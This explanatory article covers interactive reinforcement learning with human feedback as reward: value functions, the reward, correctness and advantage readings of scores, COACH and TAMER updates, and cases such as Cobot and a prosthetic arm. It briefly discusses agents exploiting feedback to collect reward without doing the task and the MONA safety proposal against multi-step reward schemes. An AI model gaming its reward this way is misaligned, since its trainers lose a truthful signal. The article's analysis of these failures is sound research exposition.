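# One-Step Human Feedback as Reward in Interactive Reinforcement Learning: What It Assumes and How It Fails

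## Teaching an agent by reward and punishment

In interactive reinforcement learning, a person, called the trainer, watches a software agent or robot act and scores what it does. A learning algorithm changes the agent's behaviour in response to these scores, which researchers call feedback. The trainer writes no code and does not have to demonstrate the task. The simplest version of the method treats each score as the task's own reward for the step the agent has just taken, so the trainer judges only that step and the algorithm works out its later consequences. This works only if trainers score that way, and many of the method's difficulties arise because they may mean something else by a score.

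Training an agent by reward and punishment is appealing because judging a task is often easier than performing it. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2019) notes that trainers need to judge performance accurately but need not be experts at the task themselves, and describes an experiment in which an agent outperformed the people who had trained it. The wider family of methods is now best known through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers use to fine-tune language models. The usual feedback in that setting is a comparison between two outputs, according to *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024). Scoring single actions while the agent is still acting is an older approach.

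At each step of a training session, the agent takes an action and its situation changes. The trainer responds by pressing a key or moving a slider. Software turns the response into a number, the algorithm uses the number to adjust the agent's behaviour, and the agent acts again. In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2014), trainers had two keys, worth +1 and −1, and could praise or scold more strongly by pressing faster. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017), people trained a virtual dog with a slider whose labels ran from a mild electric shock and scolding, through "Do Nothing", to praise and treats. The software recorded the slider's position as a number from −50 to 50.

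Some agents also receive a reward that a programmer has written, and the trainer's feedback is added to it. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) distinguishes adding a signal in this way from reward replacement, where the new signal takes the place of the old one. In the simplest interactive case, the trainer's feedback is the only evaluation the agent gets. The trainer or experimenter still has a standard of success for the task, but the algorithm has no access to it. Knox and Stone therefore measure both how well the agent maximises the quantity its designer specified and how well its behaviour does the task the trainer had in mind. An agent can do very well on the first measure and badly on the second.

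### States, rewards and values

Reinforcement learning models the agent's surroundings as a Markov decision process, or MDP. At each time step, the agent is in a state s, a description of the situation that includes everything relevant to what can happen next, and it chooses an action a. A transition rule T(s′|s,a) gives the probability that the next state will be s′. The agent's policy π gives the probability π(s,a) that it chooses action a in state s.

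The task reward, R(s,a), is a number that defines how good action a in state s is for the task at that step, leaving later consequences aside. Leaving them aside is what makes the reward simple to state, and also what makes it a poor guide if one looks at it alone, because a costly step may open the way to a large gain. Algorithms therefore aim at the return, the sum of present and future rewards with later ones weighted down:

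return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the reward for the present step, r₂ the reward for the step after it, and so on. The discount factor γ is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much later reward counts. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 adds 10 to the return if it comes at once, 9 if it comes one step later and 8.1 if it comes two steps later. With γ = 0, only r₁ counts. An episodic task has an end state, such as a goal, and reward stops when the agent reaches it. A continuing task never ends, and a discount factor below 1 keeps its endless sum of rewards finite.

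Two value functions record what return to expect. The action value Q(s,a) is the expected return when the agent starts in s, takes action a, and follows its policy from then on. The state value V(s) is the expected return when it follows its policy from s onwards, which makes V the average of the Q values, weighted by how often the agent chooses each action:

Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ Σₛ′ T(s′|s,a) V(s′)

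V(s) = Σₐ π(s,a) Q(s,a)

In words, an action is worth its immediate reward plus the discounted value of wherever it leads. Subtracting one value from the other gives the advantage:

A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s)

The advantage is positive when an action is better than what the agent usually does in that state and negative when it is worse. All three quantities depend on the agent's policy, so they change when its behaviour changes. An optimal policy achieves the highest possible value in every state, and its values are written Q* and V*.

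### Two cells and a goal

A very small task is enough to show most of what can go right or wrong. Two cells, A and B, lie in a line, with a goal G at the right-hand end:

A – B – G

The agent can move left or right. Moving right takes it from A to B, and from B to G, where the episode ends. Moving left takes it from B to A, and in A it stays where it is. Every step has a task reward of −1, except the step into G, which earns +10. The discount factor is 0.9.

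It is easiest to work backwards from the goal. In B, moving right earns 10 and ends the episode, so V*(B) = 10. In A, moving right costs 1 and puts the agent in B:

Q*(A, right) = −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8

No other course does better, so V*(A) = 8. Moving left in A also costs 1, but the agent is then still in A with the whole journey ahead of it:

Q*(A, left) = −1 + 0.9 × 8 = 6.2

In A, moving right towards the goal and bumping against the wall both earn −1 immediately. Moving right is better by 1.8 only because of the rewards that follow, so someone who looked only at the immediate reward would have no reason to prefer it.

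### What a feedback number could mean

When a trainer presses the +1 key, the agent could treat it as an incentive to repeat the action or as a sign that the action was right. *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015) illustrates this ambiguity with Eve, a four-year-old who gets a hug and some stickers when she uses the toilet for the first time. Her parents may expect her to do it again to get more stickers, which she loves, or they may expect her to take the stickers as a sign that she has done the right thing.

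Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, turn the possibilities into formulas. If f(s,a) is the number the trainer gives for action a in state s, then reward feedback is

f(s,a) = R(s,a)

so that the trainer simply reports the task reward for the step. The agent should collect as much of it as it can over time, as with any other reward.

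Correctness feedback reports whether the action matches what the trainer wants done in that state. The trainer has a target policy in mind, and

f(s,a) = 1 if a is the target action in s, and 0 otherwise.

Shah and colleagues call this policy feedback, while Ho and colleagues call it action feedback and use a negative number for a mismatch. In both cases, the trainer uses the number to judge the agent's choice of action. The trainer has already considered where the action leads, because whether it is correct depends on what the task requires later.

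A third possibility brings in the agent's own record. Eve's parents might give her a sticker because she did better than she usually does, and would not dream of giving one to her ten-year-old brother for the same feat. This is advantage feedback:

f(s,a) = A(s,a)

MacGlashan and colleagues proposed the advantage function as a model of how people score. Under this model, the trainer needs some idea of how the agent currently behaves, which in practice means estimating its policy by watching it.

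The three readings give quite different numbers in the two-cell task. The advantage depends on the agent's current behavior, so it has two columns, one for an agent that still picks left or right at random and one for an agent that already goes right every time.

| Cell and action | Reward | Correctness | Advantage, random agent | Advantage, trained agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, right | −1 | 1 | +1.3 | 0 |
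| A, left | −1 | 0 | −1.3 | −1.8 |
| B, right | +10 | 1 | +4.2 | 0 |
| B, left | −1 | 0 | −4.2 | −3.8 |

A trainer who accurately reports task reward gives the good move in A the same negative number as the bad move. A trainer who marks correctness always scores a good move above a bad one, but the marks do not show that the step into the goal matters more than the step before it. A trainer who scores by advantage gives the random agent a positive number for going right, but gives the trained agent zero for the same move. A zero in the table can therefore mean that a move was wrong, under correctness feedback, or that it was no better or worse than the agent's usual behavior, under advantage feedback.

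The key press doesn't show which of these the trainer intended. Zhang and colleagues consider interpreting feedback correctly one of the main challenges of the approach, because the interpretation determines how the algorithm uses the number. The designer has to choose an interpretation, usually before meeting the trainer.

### Two senses of "myopic"

In this literature, "myopic" often describes either the trainer's feedback or the agent. Shah and colleagues call reward feedback myopic because the trainer judges only the present step and does not have to consider future rewards. Knox and Stone call an agent fully myopic when its discount factor γ is 0, so that it picks the action with the highest predicted immediate feedback. It is clearer to call such an agent a one-step learner, and to call an agent with γ near 1, which picks actions to maximise return, a long-horizon learner. Either kind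 of learner can have a short-sighted or far-sighted trainer.

In cell A, a trainer who judges only the present step gives −1 for both moves. A long-horizon learner can still work out the values 8 and 6.2 once it has found the +10 at the goal, but a one-step learner compares only the two scores, which are tied. If the trainer looks ahead instead and gives 8 and 6.2, or 1 and 0, the one-step learner needs only to pick the larger number. TAMER, an algorithm that Knox and Stone introduced in 2008, relies on trainers to look ahead in this way, because with γ = 0 all the foresight has to come from the person. Knox and Stone see the drawback as micromanagement, since the trainer must in effect spell out the policy and cannot simply convey the goal. A trainer who looks ahead is also mismatched with a long-horizon learner, because the scores already include future reward and the algorithm adds it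 again.

Knox and Stone were the first to point out that designers who work with human trainers have tended to set the discount factor, γ, low. They note that γ is rarely below 0.9 when a programmer writes the reward. In the earlier projects with human trainers that they list, it was mostly between 0.7 and 0.9, and in TAMER it was 0. One project used 0.99, but its time steps lasted 5 milliseconds, so a reward one second away was discounted to about 13 per cent of its full value.

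The safety proposal *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) deliberately uses the difference between the two senses. It trains a short-sighted agent, using only the immediate reward for each action, but that reward can include an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The aim is to remove the agent's incentive to set up undesired plans that would earn it reward several steps later.

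### From Cobot to reward feedback

People were using human scores as reward before much of this vocabulary existed. In May 2000 researchers released a learning version of Cobot, a software agent that proposed topics, introduced people to each other and started word games in the text-based online community LambdaMOO. Users could invoke a "reward" or "punish" verb on it at any time, and a hug or a spank counted as a weaker signal of the same sort. Isbell, Shelton and colleagues, in *Cobot*, report 3,171 such events from 254 users in five months, which they used as reward in a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, used a simulated kitchen robot to test whether human scores behave like that kind of reward. TAMER followed in 2008 with its one-step learner. Psychologists joined in during the next decade.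 The 2015 study with Eve and her stickers led to a longer one by Ho, Cushman and colleagues, *People teach with rewards and punishments as communication, not reinforcements*. Between the two, in 2017, MacGlashan and colleagues argued for treating scores as advantage. Shah and colleagues named reward feedback in 2021 and analysed it beside its two alternatives.

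## Feedback equal to the task reward: what it spares the trainer and what it requires

A trainer who gives reward feedback doesn't have to forecast, which is why Shah and colleagues call it "convenient since it is myopic". The longer the task, the more forecasting this avoids. If the two-cell corridor had twenty cells, the trainer would still give −1 for every step except the last, which would get +10. A trainer who scored each move by its long-run value would have to work out, with γ = 0.9, that in the farthest cell a step towards the goal is worth −7.3 and a bump against the wall −7.6.

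The learner's side is just as simple. Ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms take in one number per step, and the trainer's number can go where the programmed one used to go. Q-learning, a standard method, keeps an estimate of Q for every state and action and revises it after each step:

Q(s,a) ← (1 − α) Q(s,a) + α [f + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′,a′)]

The learning rate α sets how far each new observation moves the old estimate. If f is the task reward, the update is plain Q-learning, and the existing proofs that Q-learning finds an optimal policy apply unchanged. Shah and colleagues therefore describe reward feedback as the simplest extension of standard reinforcement learning to a human trainer.

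Knox and Stone describe further advantages of pairing simple rewards with a long-horizon learner. For many tasks with a goal, the trainer only needs to give 0 for a step that reaches the goal and −1 for any other step. The trainer does not need to know a good route, and the agent may find a better one than the trainer had in mind. If something later blocks the usual path, the agent can look for another way to the same goal, whereas step-by-step instructions would be useless.

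In exchange, the trainer must not give a step credit for where it leads, even when the step is plainly good.

### The COACH update, line by line

Shah and colleagues work out the mathematics for COACH, short for Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans, an algorithm that MacGlashan and colleagues designed for advantage feedback. COACH keeps no table of values. It has a policy whose probabilities depend on a set of adjustable numbers, θ, and it uses the feedback to move those numbers directly. In the simplest case there is one number for each action in each state, and a larger number makes the action more likely:

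π(s,a) = exp θ(s,a) / Σₐ′ exp θ(s,a′)

The basic update after one action is

θ ← θ + α f g, where g = ∇π(s,a) / π(s,a)

The gradient ∇π(s,a) is the direction of change in θ that raises the probability of the chosen action fastest. Positive feedback moves θ in that direction, and negative feedback moves it the opposite way. Dividing by π(s,a) makes the updates for rarely chosen actions larger, which compensates for there being fewer of them.

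This rule credits only the action just taken. In the corridor, the +10 at the goal would never reach the decision to go right in A. COACH therefore also has an eligibility trace, e, which is a running total of the g's from earlier actions:

e ← λe + g

θ ← θ + α f e

The decay λ lies between 0 and 1. At 0 the trace holds only the latest action, and at 1 it never fades.

Shah and colleagues' variant, E-COACH (for "episodic COACH"), drops λ and counts the steps t since the episode began. One episode runs as follows:

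1. Set the trace e and the step count t to zero.
2. In state sₜ, draw an action aₜ with the probabilities the policy gives.
3. Observe the next state and the trainer's feedback fₜ₊₁.
4. Add the new action to the trace: e ← e + gₜ.
5. Move the policy: θ ← θ + α γᵗ fₜ₊₁ e.
6. Add 1 to t and go back to line 2, unless the episode is over.

Line 5 applies each piece of feedback to every action so far in the episode, and the factor γᵗ gives later feedback less weight.

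### How single rewards add up to returns

Suppose the agent in the two-cell corridor goes right twice, from A to B and from B to the goal. The trainer gives −1 and then +10. Leaving out α, the first pass through line 5 changes θ by −1 × g₀, which makes going right in A less likely. On the second pass the trace holds both actions, and the change is

0.9 × 10 × (g₀ + g₁) = 9g₀ + 9g₁

The total over the episode is 8g₀ + 9g₁. The 8 is the value of going right in A. Finding it in the previous section required calculating backwards from the goal, but here it comes from two short-sighted scores and a running total. The 9 is the value of going right in B, 10, multiplied by 0.9 because the agent made that decision one step into the episode.

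Theorem 1 of Shah and colleagues is this calculation in general form. With f = R, the feedback is just the sequence of rewards r₁, r₂ and so on, and the total change over an episode is

Σₖ γᵏ rₖ₊₁ (g₀ + g₁ + … + gₖ)

Each reward multiplies all the actions that came before it. The same products can be grouped by action, so that each action multiplies all the rewards that came after it:

Σₜ γᵗ gₜ (rₜ₊₁ + γrₜ₊₂ + γ²rₜ₊₃ + …)

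The bracket is the return from step t onwards. Its average, given the state and the action, is Q(sₜ,aₜ), so the expected change is

Σₜ γᵗ E[gₜ Q(sₜ,aₜ)]

This expression is the policy gradient, the direction in which a small change of θ most increases the expected return from the start of the episode. REINFORCE, an older algorithm, estimates the same quantity by waiting until the episode is over and adding up the rewards after each action. E-COACH instead credits each reward to the actions before it, so it can respond while the trainer is still watching.

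The bracket is a return only because each f is the reward for a single step. If the trainer had looked ahead and given 8 and 10 for the two moves, the coefficient of g₀ would have been 8 + 0.9 × 10 = 17, which counts the reward at the goal twice.

### What the theorem guarantees

Shah and colleagues state the result as convergence under reward feedback, but their calculation shows only that an episode moves θ uphill on average. They then use general results about gradient ascent to conclude that E-COACH reaches either a local optimum, where no small change improves the policy, or a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but some small changes would still help. Neither has to be the best policy, although they cite work in which slightly modified methods escape saddle points.

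According to Nota and Thomas (2019), in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, the general results require a bounded, smooth objective and suitable step sizes and noise. Suitable step sizes usually shrink over time, while E-COACH as published has a fixed α. Shah and colleagues cite *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues, 2019), which proves convergence to the global optimum for a policy with separate parameters for every state and action, given exact gradients and starting states that cover the task well. But a trainer who scores one episode at a time supplies a noisy estimate of the gradient, and a robot that navigates by camera cannot have a parameter for every possible image.

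The derivation also has a gap. Replacing the bracket with Q(sₜ,aₜ) assumes that one policy chose all the actions in the episode, but line 5 changes the policy after every step. Suppose the agent in A goes left or right with equal probability, controlled by a single parameter. It bumps against the wall and gets −1. With a learning rate of 1, this raises the probability of going right from 50 to 62 per cent before the next move, so the rewards that follow come from a better policy than the one whose Q appears in the formula. With a learning rate of 0.1, the probability rises to just over 51 per cent. The error shrinks with the learning rate α, so the theorem holds in the limit of very small steps, or for a version of the algorithm that updates the policy only when the episode ends.

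Neither suits a person who wants to see results. MacGlashan and colleagues used COACH to teach a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, five behaviours in under two minutes each. The robot made a decision every 33 milliseconds, or about 3,600 in two minutes. For the strongest praise the trace decay was λ = 0.9999, so a decision from the start of a two-minute session would still have about 70 per cent of its weight at the end, after the policy had changed many times. The robot still learned all five behaviours, which suggests that the resulting error is often tolerable, though the test involved one expert trainer who did not give pure reward feedback. A later version of COACH for neural networks, described in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019), addresses this error by storing with each step the probability that the policy gave to the action at the time, and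 using that probability when it builds a trace from old experience.

Baxter, Bartlett and Weaver (2011), in *Experiments with Infinite-Horizon, Policy-Gradient Estimation*, used programmed rewards to compare updating the policy at every step with updating it only after a careful estimate of the gradient. On a three-state problem, the second method reliably came close to the best policy in fewer than 100 steps, about ten times faster than the first. They attributed this to its more aggressive use of each estimate, so the comparison does not isolate the harm done by a changing policy, though it does show that updating at every step can be a slow way to learn even without a human trainer.

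### A choice between 4 then 10, and 10 at once

Shah and colleagues introduced the factor γᵗ because the original COACH makes no use of the discount factor. They illustrate the danger with five states in a line. The agent starts in the middle. If it goes left it collects 4 and then 10, and if it goes right it collects 10 and nothing more:

value of left = 4 + 10γ

value of right = 10

Going left and going right are worth the same at γ = 0.6. Above that the agent should go left, and below it, right. At γ = 0.5, left is worth 9 and right is worth 10. COACH with a trace that never fades adds up the rewards without discounting them, gets 14 for left, and goes left.

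The trainer gives the same feedback, 4, 10 and 10, whatever γ is. Someone who reports rewards one step at a time cannot tell the learner how much the later ones matter, so the designer has to set γ separately. A wrong value can reverse the agent's choice even when every score is accurate.

The outcome in this example depends on the trace's decay, λ. When λ is below 1, COACH multiplies each reward by λ for every step since the action, as discounting does. Baxter and colleagues use the same trace rule in an algorithm for programmed rewards. With λ = 0.5, left totals 4 + 5 = 9 and COACH goes right, as it should. With λ = 0.95, the value MacGlashan and colleagues chose for ordinary praise and punishment on the robot, left totals 13.5 and COACH goes left.

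Shah and colleagues accept that λ can discount future rewards, but object that it cannot fully replace γ. In E-COACH, γ reduces a reward according to its distance from the action, and it also gives decisions late in an episode less weight than early ones, as the policy gradient requires. A trace with λ = γ does only the first. Nota and Thomas prove that an update that doesn't give late decisions less weight need not be the gradient of any function. They construct a task where such an update leads to the worst possible behaviour, because one parameter controls every choice and a tempting but ruinous later choice outweighs the first one. The update drives the undiscounted return towards −99, although the opposite policy would earn 99. However, *Analysis of On-Policy Policy Gradient Methods Under Distribution Mismatch* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) proves that the unweighted update still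 reaches the optimum when every state has its own parameters and the updates are exact averages.

Shah and colleagues therefore go too far in claiming that COACH ends up with a suboptimal policy whenever γ is not 1. The policy can be suboptimal if λ does not match γ, or if states share parameters, as they do in nearly any realistic robot.

The drawback of the weighting in E-COACH is that feedback has less effect later in an episode. With γ = 0.9, feedback fifty steps in has about half a per cent of the effect of feedback at the start. In a continuing task, the agent would almost stop learning unless someone reset the step count. Nota and Thomas found no explicit weighting of this kind in the implementations of eight popular policy-gradient algorithms, so most practitioners evidently prefer to do without it.

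### What has to be true of the trainer and the learner

All of this holds only if the trainer's numbers behave like a reward function. Shah and colleagues put the condition briefly, as consistent feedback. For MacGlashan and colleagues, the feedback must follow a rule that does not change, and the trainer must intend the agent to maximise it. Spelled out, the conditions are these:

- The trainer gives feedback after every step, since the algorithm will treat a missing response as a reward of zero.
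- The trainer keeps to one scale with a meaningful zero, so that +1 is worth the same in the tenth minute as in the first and 0 always stands for a step that neither gains nor costs anything.
- The feedback depends only on the state and the action, and not on the trainer's mood, the previous score or the route by which the agent arrived.
- The feedback does not depend on the learner's progress, so the hundredth correct turn earns as much as the first.
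- The trainer can see whatever makes a step good or bad for the task.
- The learner has the right horizon and the right ending rule, because the same rewards can favour different behaviour under another γ or if the task stops at another point.

A programmed reward function meets the first four conditions automatically, but a person has to work to meet them, and some of that work undoes the original convenience. MacGlashan and colleagues warn that the trainer must make sure the feedback contains no "unanticipated exploits", meaning ways to collect a high total without doing what the trainer wants. True task rewards avoid this problem if the task is well defined. A person's scores only approximate those rewards, and small errors can add up over a sequence of steps, which a trainer who judges one step at a time has no occasion to notice.

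Shah and colleagues mention right after their proof that people do not typically give one-step reward. Bahrpeyma (2026) goes further and argues that the central theoretical contribution of research on training by human scores is the recognition that human feedback is not an MDP reward. On that view, Theorem 1 is correct but applies to a kind of trainer that designers will rarely encounter.

### Why not write the reward down?

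If a trainer can report R(s,a) perfectly at every step, an alternative is to write R down once and let a program report it. In the corridor task, the function takes one line of code, and the program can apply it for a million episodes without getting tired or making input errors. For tasks like this, a human who reports the reward faithfully adds only expense, unless that person cannot program and no programmer is available.

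The better argument for a human trainer is that in some tasks people can recognise a good step even though nobody can define it in advance. Isbell, Shelton and colleagues (2000), in *A Social Reinforcement Learning Agent*, wanted Cobot to say things that chat room users would find useful or amusing. They considered it impossible to write rules for when each remark was appropriate, and expected any rules to become outdated soon as tastes changed. Pilarski, Dawson and colleagues, in *Online Human Training of a Myoelectric Prosthesis Controller via Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of an amputee who wants an artificial arm to zip up a new backpack. Even in a clinic, it may be hard to express that as joint angles or existing gestures, but the user can still tell whether the arm is doing it.

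This makes the assumption f = R hardest to check when it would be most useful, which is when nobody can write R down and there is nothing to compare the trainer's scores with. An experimenter who can write R down can easily make that comparison but hardly needs the scores. A person who cannot put the task's reward into words may also find it difficult to separate what a step is worth in itself from what it leads to, as reward feedback requires.

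Some designers split the reward between a programmer and a human trainer. In GUIDE, a recent system described in *Pref-GUIDE* (2025), the programmer writes the easy part, a reward at the end of the task, and a person watching in real time gives a continuous score along the way. The algorithm combines the two numbers directly. It also trains a model to predict the person's scores, and the model supplies them after the person leaves. The programmed reward ties the agent's learning to the actual task, but the human scores still have to meet the conditions above, and the model will reproduce whatever scale and zero point the person used.

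### A chat-room agent and an artificial arm

MacGlashan and colleagues name Cobot and the prosthesis controller as two cases where treating human feedback as reward has had some success. Both used a policy-gradient algorithm, and in both the designers had good reason not to write the reward themselves.

Every few minutes, Cobot chose one of nine actions, which included staying silent, commenting on the mood of the room and starting a "roll call", a local word game in which people agree with a phrase one after another. It learned a separate policy for each user, so that the most active trainers could not dominate, and combined the policies of whoever was present. In five months it took 63,123 actions, and users rewarded or punished roughly one in twenty. Of the 254 users who gave any feedback, 218 gave it 20 times or fewer.

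For most users, Cobot's policy stayed close to choosing at random. It did learn from the few who had firm preferences and expressed them. One user, whom Isbell and colleagues call User M, gave feedback 594 times and clearly liked roll calls. The policy for User M came to choose them with probability 0.99. User S gave feedback only 69 times, and the policy for User S chose social commentary with probability 0.38, compared with 0.11 under random choice. When either user entered the room, Cobot's behaviour shifted noticeably towards what that person liked.

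But the average reward fell over time, even though Cobot was learning. This was partly because people grew bored with things they had once enjoyed, and partly because satisfied users gave less feedback, as Users M and S did when Cobot came to match their preferences. A programmed reward function would have kept rewarding good behaviour. Isbell and colleagues concluded that average reward, the usual measure of success in reinforcement learning, was inadequate and perhaps inappropriate here, so they instead judged Cobot by how well its policies matched each user's pattern of rewards.

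Cobot therefore succeeded despite breaking several of the conditions listed above, but those conditions mattered little in its setting. For most users the learned preferences hardly depended on the state, and one remark probably had little effect on the room several minutes later. When actions barely affect what follows, the action with the best immediate reward also has the best return. A user who meant "that was worth one point" and a user who meant "that was the right thing to do" would have taught Cobot the same policy, so we cannot infer from its success which they meant.

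Pilarski and colleagues set a harder control problem. Their learner moved the wrist and elbow of a simulated robotic arm in response to electrical signals recorded from the muscles of one able-bodied subject, who reached, relaxed and retracted an arm on cue. During training, a person saw the arm's target position drawn over its actual position and could press a key to give a reward of +0.5 or −0.5. Otherwise the reward was 0. After less than ten minutes of the user's time, the arm followed the target angles for most of the evaluation period, both on the training signals and on signals recorded on another day.

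Pilarski and colleagues also trained the arm with a written reward: +1 when both joints were within 0.1 radians of their targets, and −0.5 otherwise. This also worked, keeping the joints inside the target region most of the time. Sparse key presses can therefore replace a programmed reward in this task, but the task did not need a person, because the experimenters knew the right angles. The benefit to an amputee with a goal that nobody can write down had yet to be demonstrated.

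In some positions the arm consistently settled a little above or below the target, which Pilarski and colleagues attribute to the trainer's scores, since the trainer judged by eye what was close enough. This may be an advantage in a prosthesis, which is meant to satisfy its user. The task also required little foresight. With its 5-millisecond steps, the learner gave most weight to roughly the next half second, and an arm that moves towards its target position soon looks better to anyone watching. Like Cobot's, the task was continuing, so the agent could not end its supply of reward by reaching a goal.

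Pilarski and colleagues warn about inconsistent feedback. Their algorithm predicts future reward, and when the actual reward differs sharply from the prediction, it varies its actions more to find something better. This is useful if the user's wishes have changed. But if the trainer stops pressing the key for a movement they used to reward, the algorithm receives zeros where it predicted positive reward and may begin to abandon a good policy. Cobot's most devoted trainers also stopped giving feedback once it was doing what they liked.

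## How different learners respond to the same feedback

A trainer's scores teach the right behaviour only if the agent's algorithm uses them as the trainer meant. COACH with a long trace can learn good behaviour from one-step rewards. TAMER, given the same rewards, can end up wandering at random, although it learns quickly from trainers who score differently.

### Learning to predict the trainer

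Knox and Stone (2008), in *TAMER*, turned training into a prediction problem. Their agent builds a model, Ĥ(s,a), of the number the trainer would give for action a in state s, and then does whatever it expects the trainer to score highest. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, set out the general loop, which runs once per time step:

1. Read the trainer's feedback h since the last step.
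2. If h is not zero, compare it with the prediction: error = h − Ĥ(s,a).
3. Adjust the model so that its prediction for that action moves part of the way towards h.
4. In the new state, predict the feedback for every available action.
5. Take the action with the highest prediction, choosing at random if there is a tie.

If the model is a simple table with one entry for each state and action, line 3 is

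Ĥ(s,a) ← Ĥ(s,a) + α [h − Ĥ(s,a)]

where α is again the learning rate. Tetris has far too many possible boards for a table. The 2008 version therefore describes each possible placement of a falling piece by how it would change a set of measurements of the board, multiplies each change by a learned weight, and adds up the results. One score then alters the predictions for many boards that the trainer has never seen.

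Fitting a function to labelled examples in this way is supervised learning, with each action as an example and the trainer's score as its label. Q-learning with γ = 0 gives the same rule, because the update loses its term for future value and becomes a running average of the feedback. Knox and Stone (2014) point out that supervised learning lets a designer draw on a larger body of research, including established methods for model selection, whereas methods for approximating long-run values are less mature. To match scores to actions, the algorithm also needs to allow only for the trainer's reaction time, rather than trace a score back dozens of steps.

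This simplicity leaves the trainer to account for an action's later effects. A Tetris placement may clear no lines now but make it possible to clear several later, and TAMER will learn to prefer it only if the trainer praises it immediately. Knox and Stone assume that an attentive trainer will do this. They therefore describe the human's scores as direct labels on behaviour and warn that the scores are not an exact replacement for an MDP's reward function.

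A learner that always takes the action with the highest predicted feedback still tries new actions, because each time the trainer criticizes a bad action, its prediction drops, until another action ranks higher. Knox and Stone found this exploration sufficient in the tasks they tried, but it fails if there is a good action the trainer doesn't know about.

In Tetris, human trainers' knowledge helped agents learn very quickly at first but then limited how well they could play. Nine people trained agents with TAMER for the 2009 paper. After two practice runs, their agents cleared an average of 65.89 lines in the third game. The best methods that learned without a trainer cleared almost no lines at that stage, and three of them made no progress for at least the first 100 games. Those three eventually averaged between 3,183 and 586,103 lines, after 1,500 to 5,000 games. TAMER's trainers had mostly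 stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game, saying they didn't think they could improve the agent further.

Nineteen people also trained agents on Mountain Car, in which a simulated car must rock back and forth between two hills to build enough momentum to climb one. For the first five episodes, their agents beat a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that Knox and Stone had tuned for performance over twenty episodes. After that, the two performed about equally well. The experimenters told none of the trainers how the algorithm worked. The results suggest that people take later consequences into account at least some of the time without being asked to.

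Because of line 3, a reward can make the agent less likely to repeat the action it followed. Suppose the agent predicts 4 for staying still, because the trainer once pressed the reward key many times in quick succession, and 3.5 for moving forward. The agent stays still, and the trainer rewards it with a single key press. With α = 0.2, the prediction for staying still falls to 3.4, so next time the agent moves forward. MacGlashan and colleagues deliberately produced this failure with a TurtleBot, which drove off after a single reward for staying where it was. Under COACH, the same key press would have made staying still more likely, because any positive number strengthens the action it follows.

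### One experience, two learners

The two-cell corridor shows what happens when TAMER receives reward feedback. The trainer gives −1 for every step except the one into the goal, which gets +10. A TAMER agent and a Q-learning agent with γ = 0.9 both start with all estimates at zero and use a learning rate of 0.5.

Suppose both learners go right twice in the first episode. Both lower their estimate for going right in A to −0.5 and raise their estimate for going right in B to 5. In the second episode, both start by going left in A, because going left still has an estimate of 0, which is now the higher one. They hit the wall and lower that estimate to −0.5 too. Suppose both then break the tie by going right.

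The agents have behaved identically and received the same feedback so far, but their updates now differ for the first time. TAMER compares the −1 for going right in A with its prediction of −0.5 and lowers the prediction to −0.75. Q-learning adds the discounted value of the cell it has reached to the −1, so its target is −1 + 0.9 × 5 = 3.5, and its estimate rises to 1.5. Both agents then step into the goal.

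| Estimate after two episodes | TAMER | Q-learning |
|---|---|---|
| A, right | −0.75 | 1.5 |
| A, left | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| B, right | 7.5 | 7.5 |

In the third episode, the Q-learning agent heads for the goal, while the TAMER agent bumps against the wall again. More training does not help the TAMER agent because its two predictions for A both approach −1. These correctly predict the trainer's feedback, but when they are tied, the agent chooses at random.

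In a corridor this short, coin tossing delays the agent only slightly, since it soon reaches B and takes the right action there. In a corridor of twenty cells, however, it would toss a coin in nineteen of them. Starting from the far end, it would need 381 steps on average to reach the goal, compared with 20 by the direct route. This happens even though the trainer has made no mistakes and the model of the trainer is correct, because the agent cannot use the information that the goal is worth reaching until it is one step away.

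### Matching the trainer's foresight to the learner's

Somebody has to take the future into account, and it should be either the trainer or the learner. That leaves two combinations that work and two that can fail:

| | One-step learner | Long-horizon learner |
|---|---|---|
| **Trainer scores the step alone** | Fails: nobody looks ahead, so both moves in A score −1 | Works: the learner calculates 8 and 6.2 |
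| **Trainer allows for what follows** | Works: the learner picks the higher score | Can fail: the future counts twice, and the agent may do better by never finishing |

The two working combinations require different things of the trainer's scores. A one-step learner compares scores only within a single state, so in A, scores of 100 and −3 would work as well as 8 and 6.2. The trainer could also be generous in A and strict in B. Under Knox and Stone's condition, the model must rank the actions in each state in the same order as the trainer does, but it need not reproduce the scores themselves. A real model that generalises between similar states needs somewhat more consistency, because a score in one state also affects its predictions in others.

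A long-horizon learner adds up scores from different states, so their scale and zero point both matter. As a result, the scores people find easiest to invent are the ones it is most likely to misuse. If the trainer in the corridor adds 2 to every score, making an ordinary step worth +1, a one-step learner behaves as before, but a long-horizon learner now earns reward for every step it spends away from the goal.

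With a discount factor between 0 and 1, the trainer and the learner share the work of looking ahead. Most of the low values that Knox and Stone collected from earlier projects fell in this range. In episodic tasks, Thomaz and Breazeal's simulated kitchen robot used 0.75, and a robot trained by voice used 0.9. In continuing tasks, Cobot used 0.7, and two robot projects from 2011 used 0.75 and 0.9. Pilarski and colleagues' prosthesis controller combined 0.99 with very short time steps.

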